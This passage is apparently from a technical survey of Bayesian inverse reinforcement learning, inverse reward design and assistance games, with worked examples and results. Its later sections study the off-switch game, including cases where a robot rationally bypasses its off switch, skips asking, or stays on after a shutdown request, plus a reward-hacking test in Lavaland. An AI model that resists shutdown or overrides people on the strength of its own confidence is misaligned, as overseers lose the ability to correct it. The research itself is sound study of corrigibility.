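On the largest grid, the better sampler made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk. In these posteriors, the rewards of different squares depend on each other. The final square's reward could be mildly negative, but only if other squares' rewards were negative too, because a person may head for the final square to escape the others.

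For larger environments, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that estimates Q-values. On three standard control tasks, this took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics processor.

### Fitting a simple distribution instead

Variational methods avoid the random walk. They pick a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjust its parameters until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, took 1 to 5 minutes on the tasks that took ValueWalk hours. One neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward, while another gives a single set of Q-values. Training maximises

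Σ ln P(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ × Σ ln q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

where q is the estimated distribution of the reward. The first term makes the demonstrated actions probable, and the KL divergence keeps q close to the prior. The last term ties the networks together by making the reward implied by the Q-values probable under q. The two networks train together, so no separate planning is necessary.

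AVRIL can learn entirely from stored records, which matters in medicine because a half-trained policy can't be tried out on patients. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to daily records from intensive care. Of the methods they compared, it most accurately predicted when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average.

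They call using a single Q-function "theoretically suspect", since different rewards have different Q-values. Using only one also makes the posterior too narrow. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested AVRIL on a gridworld of nine squares. With λ = 0.2, it gave the rewards of five squares standard deviations below 0.2, when the correct values were between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty nearly vanished in eight squares, and with λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior.

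QVIRL fits a joint Gaussian distribution over Q-values. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean, a standard deviation and a list of numbers that determines its correlation with the others. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to all the Q-values in a state leaves the demonstrator's choices unchanged. QVIRL then uses the Bellman equation to convert this distribution into one over rewards, which a developer can use to train a policy to do well on average or in bad cases.

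The conversion needs the value of the best next action, and the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the maximum of two quantities at a time and replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two independent actions whose values both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler option is to use the distribution of the action with the highest mean. In this example, that would give a mean of 0, which undervalues the next state and so overestimates the reward for the transition that led there.

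Another approximation handles the likelihood, since the Boltzmann rule has no exact formula when the Q-values are uncertain. For two actions whose Q-values differ by d on average, with a variance of v in that difference, QVIRL uses

P ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βd / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

With β = 2 and d = 1, the probability of the better action is 88% if v = 0 and 79% if v = 1, so uncertainty moves the prediction towards 50%. In continuous environments, QVIRL compares its distribution with the prior only on batches of sampled steps, and the designer must choose how heavily to weight that comparison.

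### Tests of the posteriors

A calibrated posterior's 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues tested calibration on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of at most five steps in each. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference for the exact posterior, and tuned AVRIL's λ on separate gridworlds to match it.

| Method | 90% intervals containing the true reward | 90% intervals containing the expert's probability of an action | Average log density at the true reward |
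|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

The last column is higher when the posterior is more concentrated around the true reward. QVIRL nearly matches ValueWalk on all three measures, while AVRIL is badly overconfident.

Good coverage doesn't show that a method has learned much. The researchers drew the true rewards from the same Gaussian distribution that the methods used as a prior, so a method that returned the prior without using the demonstrations would also cover the true reward 90% of the time. Its average log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL's. With at most 25 observed steps for 64 squares, most of the uncertainty has to remain, and QVIRL succeeds by preserving it.

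QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. Bajgar and colleagues compared it on two Atari games with IQ-Learn, which gives a single estimate of the reward. With 20 demonstrations, QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, and IQ-Learn scored 20.0 and 740. The differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

The researchers also measured the log-likelihood of expert actions that the methods had not seen. QVIRL got −2.09 on Pong and −5.19 on Space Invaders, much better than IQ-Learn's −12.43 and −8.99. But if these are averages per action, QVIRL's probabilities were still poor, because assigning equal probability to each game's six actions would score −1.79. These games had no exact posterior to compare with, so QVIRL's calibration on them is unknown.

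A robot can also use its uncertainty to decide which demonstrations to request, a practice called active learning. In the gridworlds, the program chose up to 30 starting squares, each time picking the one where a demonstration was expected to reveal the most about the reward. QVIRL improved nearly as much as ValueWalk with the requests it chose, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, QVIRL started with one demonstration and then requested further 10-step segments, choosing among 100 starting states. It learned substantially faster than with random requests, whether the requests were chosen to reveal the most about the reward or to reduce the risk of a large regret. ValueWalk is too slow to serve as a reference on this task.

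### Calibration for real people

The expert in the gridworld tests was a program that followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, and the methods assumed the same rule and β. The tests therefore show how accurately each method approximates the posterior when its model of the person is correct. They don't show that 90% of QVIRL's intervals would contain a real person's reward.

Nobody can check that directly, because a real person's true reward isn't available for comparison. *Human irrationality* explains that asking people to report their rewards wouldn't help, because experimenters would need to know how biases affect the reports. The paper therefore simulates biased people and calculates exact posteriors, so approximation error can't explain bad results. It scores each posterior by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. With 64 equally likely rewards,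 a robot that ignores the person's behaviour scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

Some robots that wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule became more confident but less accurate after watching the person, and did worse than if they had kept the prior. Robots that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than those that assumed the Boltzmann rule, so a rough model of a person's biases can be useful.

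Using demonstrations from people playing Lunar Lander, Hong and Bhatia found that small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. But they estimated a single best reward, so their experiment doesn't test whether a posterior would have had the right width. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments used simulated experts that didn't follow the Boltzmann rule, such as one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method found better rewards and policies than Ng and Russell's, but these results don't measure calibration either.

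A developer can at least check a model's predictions of people's choices, because choices are observable. If people make a choice half the time when the model predicts 90%, the model is wrong. Accurate predictions are weaker evidence that the model is right about the rewards, since very different rewards can predict the same choices.

### Confident error

A wrong β can make a robot certain of the wrong reward. In the earlier example, suppose the person values one action a point above the other, with β = 2. In 100 choices, they will pick the better action about 88 times. A robot that assumes β = 2 will then be practically certain of reward 1. A robot that assumes β = 6 expects someone with reward 1 to pick the worse action only once in about 400 choices, so 12 such picks in 100 fit indifference better. Its probability for reward 1 falls to 5%, and after 1,000 choices it is practically zero.

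The earlier result that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward doesn't apply here, because the rescaled reward, a difference of a third of a point, isn't among the robot's candidates. A prior over a continuous range would include it, but a prior that strongly favours larger differences would still bias the inference towards them.

Assuming too low a β causes the opposite error. If the robot assumes β = 1 and also considers a difference of 2 points, it will become certain that the difference is 2, because that predicts 88 good choices in 100. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, warn that too low a value can make worse-fitting rewards look more plausible than the true one. They set β to 50, then softened the likelihood while searching to avoid getting stuck.

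Bajgar and colleagues reached a different recommendation when they tested QVIRL with the wrong β in gridworlds. They used experts at four levels of reliability and measured how much probability QVIRL gave to the best action. With little data, it did best when β understated the expert's reliability, which guards against reading too much into a few choices. Overall, slightly underestimating reliability was safer than overestimating it. The test didn't measure how accurate the reward intervals were.

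Another remedy is to infer the person's reliability, β, along with the reward. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2015) modelled how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring β in QVIRL as future work. But the data alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, so the prior has to do that.

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between, as it was when the owner pressed stop because of a child. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the person's feedback is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward.

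If the prior gives the true reward zero probability, no amount of data can correct the error. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior probability of that reward is also zero. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the remaining candidates that predict the person's choices best, even if none predicts them well. The resulting narrow intervals look the same as those from a correct model.

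Topper and colleagues address one such exclusion. Someone who wants coffee brought to the office values the robot reaching the office only if it has already collected the coffee. A prior over rewards for each square cannot represent this, because the reward depends on the past. Their method searches over reward machines, which move between a few internal states as events occur and so keep a record of what has happened. Their prior favours simple machines by giving each transition a 3/4 chance of producing no reward and a 3/5 chance of leaving the internal state unchanged.

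On three gridworld tasks, agents trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as the noisy expert. In one task, which had separate machines for weak and strong coffee, the agent earned an average reward of 2.0, compared with the expert's 1.37. The method returns only the most probable reward machine it finds, so it gives no measure of uncertainty. Topper and colleagues supplied the number of internal states and the possible reward values in advance, which ensured that the true reward was among the candidates.

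## Treating a written reward as evidence

A written reward function is also evidence about what its designer wants, and a robot can use it in Bayes' rule just as it uses demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this inverse reward design (IRD). The robot infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write that function, given the environments the designer had in mind, instead of treating the function as the definition of its task.

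### The designer's problem

IRD starts from the reward design problem, which has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly
- a world model, which is a Markov decision process without a reward and represents the environment where the designer expects the robot to work
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the robot's behaviour in that environment under each proxy

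The designer tries to pick the proxy that produces the behaviour with the most true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot knows which proxy the designer picked and everything else about the problem except the true reward.

The central assumption of inverse reward design (IRD) is that the better a proxy reward makes the agent behave in the training environment the designer had in mind, the more likely the designer is to write it. The assumption doesn't cover how the proxy performs in other environments. IRD's evidence is a written reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses behaviour, so in IRD the designer doesn't have to be able to do the task. The proxy in IRD departs from the designer's goal because the designer makes mistakes, whereas in the optimal reward problem it departs because the agent is limited.

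Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design (IRD) to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. IRD likewise interprets a reward by comparing it with the others the designer could have written.

Suppose the vase's owner can write one of two rewards. One gives 0 for a broken vase and the other gives −8, but they are otherwise the same. The owner writes the one that gives 0. The robot starts out 50% sure that the owner cares about the vase, and β is 1.

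| Where the owner tested the reward | Chance of writing 0 if the owner cares | Chance of writing 0 if not | Robot's new probability that the owner cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room without a vase | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The room with the vase | 0.9% | 96% | 0.9% |

In the room without a vase, the robot goes straight to the charger under either reward, so the owner's choice between them is no evidence of whether they care about vases. In the room with the vase, an owner who cared about it would have seen it break and would almost certainly have written the other reward.

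### The posterior and its cost

For linear rewards, the assumption becomes a Boltzmann choice among proxies:

P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w · φ(proxy)) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, and φ(proxy) is the list of feature counts that the robot would produce in the training environment by following the proxy. Their product is the true return of that behaviour. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w · φ) over every proxy that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

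P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(proxy)) / Z(w)

As with the denominator in Bayesian IRL, leaving out Z would favour candidates that make all behaviour valuable.

Z takes a lot of computation because each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do under one proxy. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are 10 billion proxies. Z also differs between candidates, so Markov chain Monte Carlo can't ignore it as it could a constant that was the same for all of them.

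Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans for each, and sums only those terms. Adding the candidate true reward to the sampled proxies helped, probably because a designer could have written that reward directly, and a random sample may contain nothing that performs as well.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths, raised to the power β:

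P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w · φ(proxy)) / Σ exp(w · φ(path))]^β

The expression in square brackets is the probability that maximum entropy IRL gives to one demonstration with the feature counts φ(proxy). Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations. The robot therefore works out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy, pretends the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times, and runs IRL. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it imagines. But the demonstrations are all copies of one piece of evidence, so if β is too high, the robot becomes as confident as if it had watched many independent ones.

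### Lavaland

The experiments took place in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. There were four versions.

In the side-effect version, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. No training map contains lava, so the posterior over lava's weight stays broad.

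The reward-hacking version has two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training, so a reward that relies on one is as likely as a reward that relies on the other. In the test, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava if the proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as the target.

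In the other two versions, lava has no feature of its own. Each square gives 50 numerical readings, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer, who has forgotten about lava, values the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, the designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 sample readings of these three terrains. In the other, the designer trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigns the values to the labels.

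The planner samples rewards from the posterior and scores each step by the lowest reward that any sample gives it, measured against the average features of the training behaviour. In a preliminary comparison, this worked better than using the single worst sample for the whole path. The researchers suggest that a small set of samples is more likely to include one that gives lava a low reward than one that gives every type of terrain a low reward at once.

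In "Inverse Reward Design", IRD robots entered lava much less often than robots that optimised the proxy literally, in both the side-effect and reward-hacking versions. The results were similar when the designer fitted a reward to raw readings, even though none of the robot's features represented lava. Many linear rewards reproduce the right behaviour on dirt and grass but assign different values to the unfamiliar readings that lava produces, so the planner avoids lava.

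Every method did worse with proxies built on the classifier. The classifier has to give each lava square one of its three labels, so it may well label at least one of them a target, and a robot that takes the proxy literally may then drive there. IRD did worse because the robot's training behaviour now depends on the labels, which are a non-linear function of the readings. IRD has to find a linear reward on the readings that reproduces this behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward is.

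These experiments show that the posterior can represent uncertainty about the right parts of the reward, but they are an easy test of the resulting behaviour because the only new thing in Lavaland, the lava, is harmful. A robot that never moved would avoid it perfectly. The experiments also used simulated designers.

### Where the assumption fails

This inference ignores signs in the written reward that the designer foresaw the new situation. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, rewards that produce similar training behaviour should count as equally likely, "regardless of which one the designer actually specified". If the vase's owner had tested the reward in the room without a vase but written −8 for breaking one, the robot would still be only 50% sure that the owner cared. A person reading that reward would conclude that the owner cares, since there was no other reason to mention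 vases. The owner can convey this to the robot by adding an environment with a vase to the training set, where the weight would affect behaviour.

The Boltzmann rule also treats designers' mistakes as random, when many are systematic. Some of these do no harm. The CARLA driving reward penalised crashes far too lightly, but if its optimal policy on the training roads was to arrive safely, that behaviour would also be consistent with a heavy penalty. Mistakes that lead to bad behaviour in training are more serious. One participant in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reward whose optimal policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. An IRD robot would treat this reward as evidence that the participant wanted it to drink forever, and with a high β the robot would be nearly certain of it.

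The robot can also have the wrong model of the agent the reward was written for. Sorg and colleagues' best reward for a short-sighted agent that hunted worms gave novelty several times the weight of eating. A robot that assumed the designer had written this reward for a perfect planner would conclude that the designer valued novelty for its own sake.

If the true reward isn't among the candidates, IRD cannot find it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which terrain is described by its colour. Lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. If a square's reward is a weighted sum of its red and green values, the target is worth the lava plus the grass, so any such reward that gives lava a negative value makes grass worth more than the target. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar mismatch by assuming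 a linear reward when the true one was quadratic. The posterior became narrow, but the policies based on it had high regret in new environments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid new things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones such as lava. This comes from the cautious planner, since the posterior allows the weight of a new thing to be either positive or negative. The researchers expected that the robot would have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

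### Several proxies

Asking for more than one reward is a simple way to get more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy reward for each training environment, so that a change that fixes one environment can't spoil another. The robot calculates each proxy's likelihood in the environment the designer wrote it for, then multiplies the likelihoods, as it would for other kinds of feedback.

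Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people in a gridworld and 60 with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Applying IRD to the single reward also reduced its regret, but separate rewards still did better. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five present, or only two, the methods performed about equally. Participants were shown the path they had to reproduce, so the study doesn't test whether people can express their own wishes this way.

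If the robot has a wrong model of one source, the sources can conflict, and multiplying their likelihoods then works badly. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. If each source makes the robot confident of a different reward, every candidate reward fits at least one source very badly. The products of the likelihoods are then all tiny, and rescaling them is likely to give a meaningless posterior.

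Multitask inverse reward design simulates paths from robots following each of the two original rewards, then fits a single reward to the mixture with maximum entropy IRL. Repeating this with different proportions of the two kinds of path gives a distribution over rewards. For the kind of planner the method assumes, following any reward in this distribution provably earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

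The distribution excludes behaviour that neither original reward would produce. In a cooking gridworld, one reward gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Cake and toast need dough, while pasta needs plain flour. A robot that tries to keep its options open should make dough if cake and toast are the only plausible goals. In a wider version of the method, each feature's weight can come from either reward, so the cake and toast weights could both be 0 and pasta could be best, and the robot therefore leaves the flour alone. The wider version is safer if both rewards are partly wrong, but the robot gets less done.

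### Choosing between proxies and environments

Mindermann and colleagues had the designer choose from a small set of proxies. In their example, Alice adjusts a flight-buying program until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, but she never penalises overnight flights because the program has not wrongly picked one. IRD learns only that the $7 flight is best. The program can learn more by asking Alice to choose between two proxies that ignore stops. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. If Alice chooses the second, she probably dislikes overnight flights enough to pay more to avoid them.

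Small sets also solve the problem of Z, which now has only one term for each proxy in the set. In simulations, choosing from small random sets gave better results in new environments than full IRD after as few as five questions, and selecting the most informative questions helped further. But the answers can't reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. If Alice's flights were all in the daytime, her answers about them wouldn't show what she thinks of overnight flights.

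The robot can instead choose which environment to ask about. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program propose driving scenes expected to reveal the most about the true reward, and the designer then revised the proxy to work in them. The current reward often failed in these scenes, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road. With 14 robotics experts as designers, this method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than proposing random or crowded scenes. If a designer notices a missing feature, the program can add it and reinterpret the earlier proxies. The method still needs a simulator that can produce the relevant scenes, so the robot can't ask about lava unless the simulator includes it.

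*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the questions to the environments a robot meets in use. The robot collects these environments in batches, asks the designer to compare proxies in each one, and plans cautiously until it has the answers. It can learn about features that were absent from training, although the tests used only simulated gridworlds. Liampas calls the pot-of-gold problem "blindness to success" and leaves it to more sophisticated planners.

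### Language models

IRD's central assumption suits language models well, because developers test a rubric or a checker on particular prompts and then train a model that will be given many others. The calculation is harder to transfer, because each term of Z would require training a language model on a different proxy, and the IRL-based approximation would require summing over all possible answers.

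Research on language models has used the idea more loosely. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) cites IRD in presenting a Bayesian framework for checking a model's objectives. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites IRD and assumes that all proxies are imperfect, but its remedy is to calibrate how strongly a proxy influences the choice among a model's answers.

Some work from 2026 leaves out the designer's reasoning. Lee and colleagues define reward design as the search for a reward whose trained policy best follows an instruction, so the reward is an output rather than evidence about what someone wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as uncertain but assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. IRD relies on the opposite assumption, that a designer's choice of proxy reflects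 the environments they had in mind.

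## When uncertainty about the reward changes the best action

Ramachandran and Amir proved that if a robot maximizes expected return and will learn nothing more about the reward, it should average the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and act as if this mean reward were certain. The spread of its uncertainty doesn't change the best action, so being unsure what its owner wants is no reason for such a robot to act more cautiously.

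### Acting on the mean reward

The proof uses the fact that return is linear in the reward. Let w(π) list policy π's expected discounted number of visits to each state from a given start, and let R list the states' rewards, so that the policy's expected return is w(π) · R. Like feature counts, the visits don't depend on the reward, so w(π) is the same for every candidate and can come outside the average:

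E[w(π) · R] = w(π) · E[R]

The left side is the policy's return averaged over the candidates, and the right side is its return under the mean reward. The two are equal for every policy, so the policy that maximises one also maximises the other. That policy also has the lowest expected regret, because the best possible return under each candidate doesn't depend on what the robot does.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for many ways of combining the losses from different starting states, but the proof covers only a single start or a plain sum over starts. For example, it doesn't extend to the expected loss from the worst start, which depends on whether large losses from different starts occur together.

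In the vase gridworld, suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its owner values the vase at 8 points and a 50% chance that the owner doesn't care about it. The expected penalty for breaking it is 4, so the short route is worth 7.1 − 4 = 3.1 and the detour is worth 3.85. The robot takes the detour, just as it would if it knew that the vase was worth 4. If the chance that the owner cares were only 30%, the short route would be worth 4.7, and the robot would take it and break the vase.

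Averaging makes sense only if the candidate reward functions share a scale. Suppose we double all the rewards of the owner who cares, which doesn't change that owner's best route. At 30%, the short route now averages 4.4 and the detour 5.0, so the robot switches to the detour. Data that don't determine the scale, such as error-free comparisons, therefore don't determine the mean reward either, so the mean depends on the prior.

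Uncertainty can still matter if the robot can learn more before it acts, or if its objective is something other than the plain average, such as doing well under the worst plausible reward.

### The value of asking

Suppose a robot comes to a strip of unfamiliar ground. Crossing it is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and a detour is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so a robot that can't learn more should cross. Now suppose it can ask its owner, who knows the ground, but asking reduces its reward by 1. It will cross if the owner says the ground is safe and take the detour otherwise, so the expected value of asking is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8.

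Ignoring any penalty for asking, the answer raises the expected return from 4 to 9, so the robot should ask whenever the penalty is less than 5. The whole gain comes from the one case in ten where the answer changes what the robot does. If the detour were worth −60, the robot would cross whatever the owner said, so the answer would not raise the expected return.

A robot that had replaced its posterior with the mean reward would miss this gain. It would treat the crossing as worth exactly 4, expect to cross whatever the answer, and value asking at 4 − 1 = 3. A robot that can still gather evidence therefore needs the whole posterior. QVIRL also relies on the posterior to choose the most useful demonstrations to request.

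The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected return of an agent that maximises it and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. The agent can always ignore what it learns, so

Σ P(answer) × max E[value | answer] ≥ max E[value]

where each maximum runs over the available actions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out how much this theorem assumes. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that work with imprecise probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information. So do some agents that aren't sure they will update correctly, and exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general for any real agent to be sure of it.

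### The off-switch game

A robot's owner may want to switch it off. An agent with a fixed reward often has a reason to prevent this, because it can't pursue the reward once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the reward would remove that reason. In their model, the robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a return of 0, or defer. If it defers, it announces its plan and waits for a person to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

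The main theorem depends on these premises:

- The robot wants what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.
- The person knows what the action is worth.
- The person allows the action if it is worth more than 0 and switches the robot off if it is worth less.
- Waiting costs nothing, and the robot obeys the decision.
- There is only one decision to make, and the person's choice is the only evidence the robot can get.
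- The robot's probabilities are correct.

With the unknown ground, crossing at once is worth 4 and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the person stops only the bad crossing. By the theorem, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is the smaller of two numbers: the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the expected harm it would do by acting at once. Here these are 9 and 5, so the advantage is 5. The advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is that the action is good.

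This works only because the person's choice depends on the value of the action. If a random fault allowed the crossing with probability p, waiting would be worth 4p, which is never more than 4.

### Relaxing the premises

People make mistakes, so suppose the person judges the ground rightly with probability q. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × q − 0.1 × 50 × (1 − q) = 14q − 5

This is more than 4 only if q is above 9/14, or about 0.64. The person has to be more reliable when the robot is more confident.

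| Robot's probability that the ground is safe | Value of crossing at once | How often the person must be right for deferring to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 64% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 95.2% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 99.5% |

A robot can be right to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the robot's confidence has to be justified. If the ground is safe 90% of the time but the robot believes it is safe 99.9% of the time, the robot will ignore a person who is right 99% of the time. Its average reward will then be 4, when deferring would have given it 8.86.

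Assuming a fixed error rate also underrates the person, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.1 would allow the good crossing 73% of the time and the bad one 0.7% of the time, so deferring would be worth about 6.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

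A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the robot can produce, because the robot gets worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Good's theorem implies only that the robot should listen, so obedience has to be assumed separately. With q = 0.6, a robot that has to obey gets 14 × 0.6 − 5 = 3.4. A robot that can hear the answer and then choose its own action gets 4, because it crosses even after a "no", when crossing is still worth about 1.4 on average. In Neth's example, an assistant decides whether to book a hotel that is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5, so the assistant stops asking if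 the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes the number of rounds and how much reward is lost by asking for feedback. ("Corrigible" describes an AI system that lets people correct it or turn it off.) Suppose the game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, and the person responds to the first proposal by telling the robot to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other one may be good, so it does better by staying on and proposing that next. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this case. If each question also reduces the reward, the robot will skip questions when it is fairly sure of the answer. Most owners would want this, since a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be nearly useless. The robots that disobey in these examples typically pause or look for more information,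 and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person rejected.

The person may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

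| Computer | Running the older code | Running the newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under the best joint plan, the assistant therefore doesn't consult a perfectly rational person half the time. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the person more information makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

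### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game where a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected shared return.

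The usual alternative to an assistance game is to learn a reward first and then train a policy on it. Once the learning stage ends, the robot has no reason to ask questions. In an assistance game, one policy covers both learning and acting, so the robot asks when the answer could change its plans, and it can work on the parts of the task it already understands.

The person's behaviour changes too. Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts as if alone, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting that way can be worse for both players. For example, the vase's owner would normally have no reason to walk near the vase. If the owner knows that the robot is watching, though, they may have reason to walk up to the vase and then around it.

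*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) builds the wrong shape. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the person knows which of two four-block shapes to build. After two blocks, one shape needs the next block at the side, while the other, an L, can take it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 25%, and the person, who wants that shape, puts a block at the side. Under ordinary IRL, someone building the L would have done the same half the time, so the probability rises only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%. The L is still more likely, so the robot completes it. A block on top would also have led to an L, so the person could not have prevented this.

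A robot that treats the person's moves as deliberate signals does better here. Someone who wanted the L could have made this clear by putting the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. In this class of games, the person can convey either goal to such a robot, whatever it believed at first. Critics object that this approach can mislead the robot if the person isn't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still makes the robot respond more to what the person does.

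Assistance games are hard to solve because the number of options can grow exponentially with the number of possible rewards. One method treats the person and the assistant as a single planner that chooses what the person would do under every possible reward. With four actions and ten rewards, that planner has 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows the reward. Its method also works for people who aren't fully rational. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gave the first provably efficient algorithms for learning to play such games over many rounds. Both players learn, and their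 total reward is measured against that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, tests of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a test with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a version of Minecraft, a person sees the plan of a house and builds it block by block, while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct change to the blocks earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

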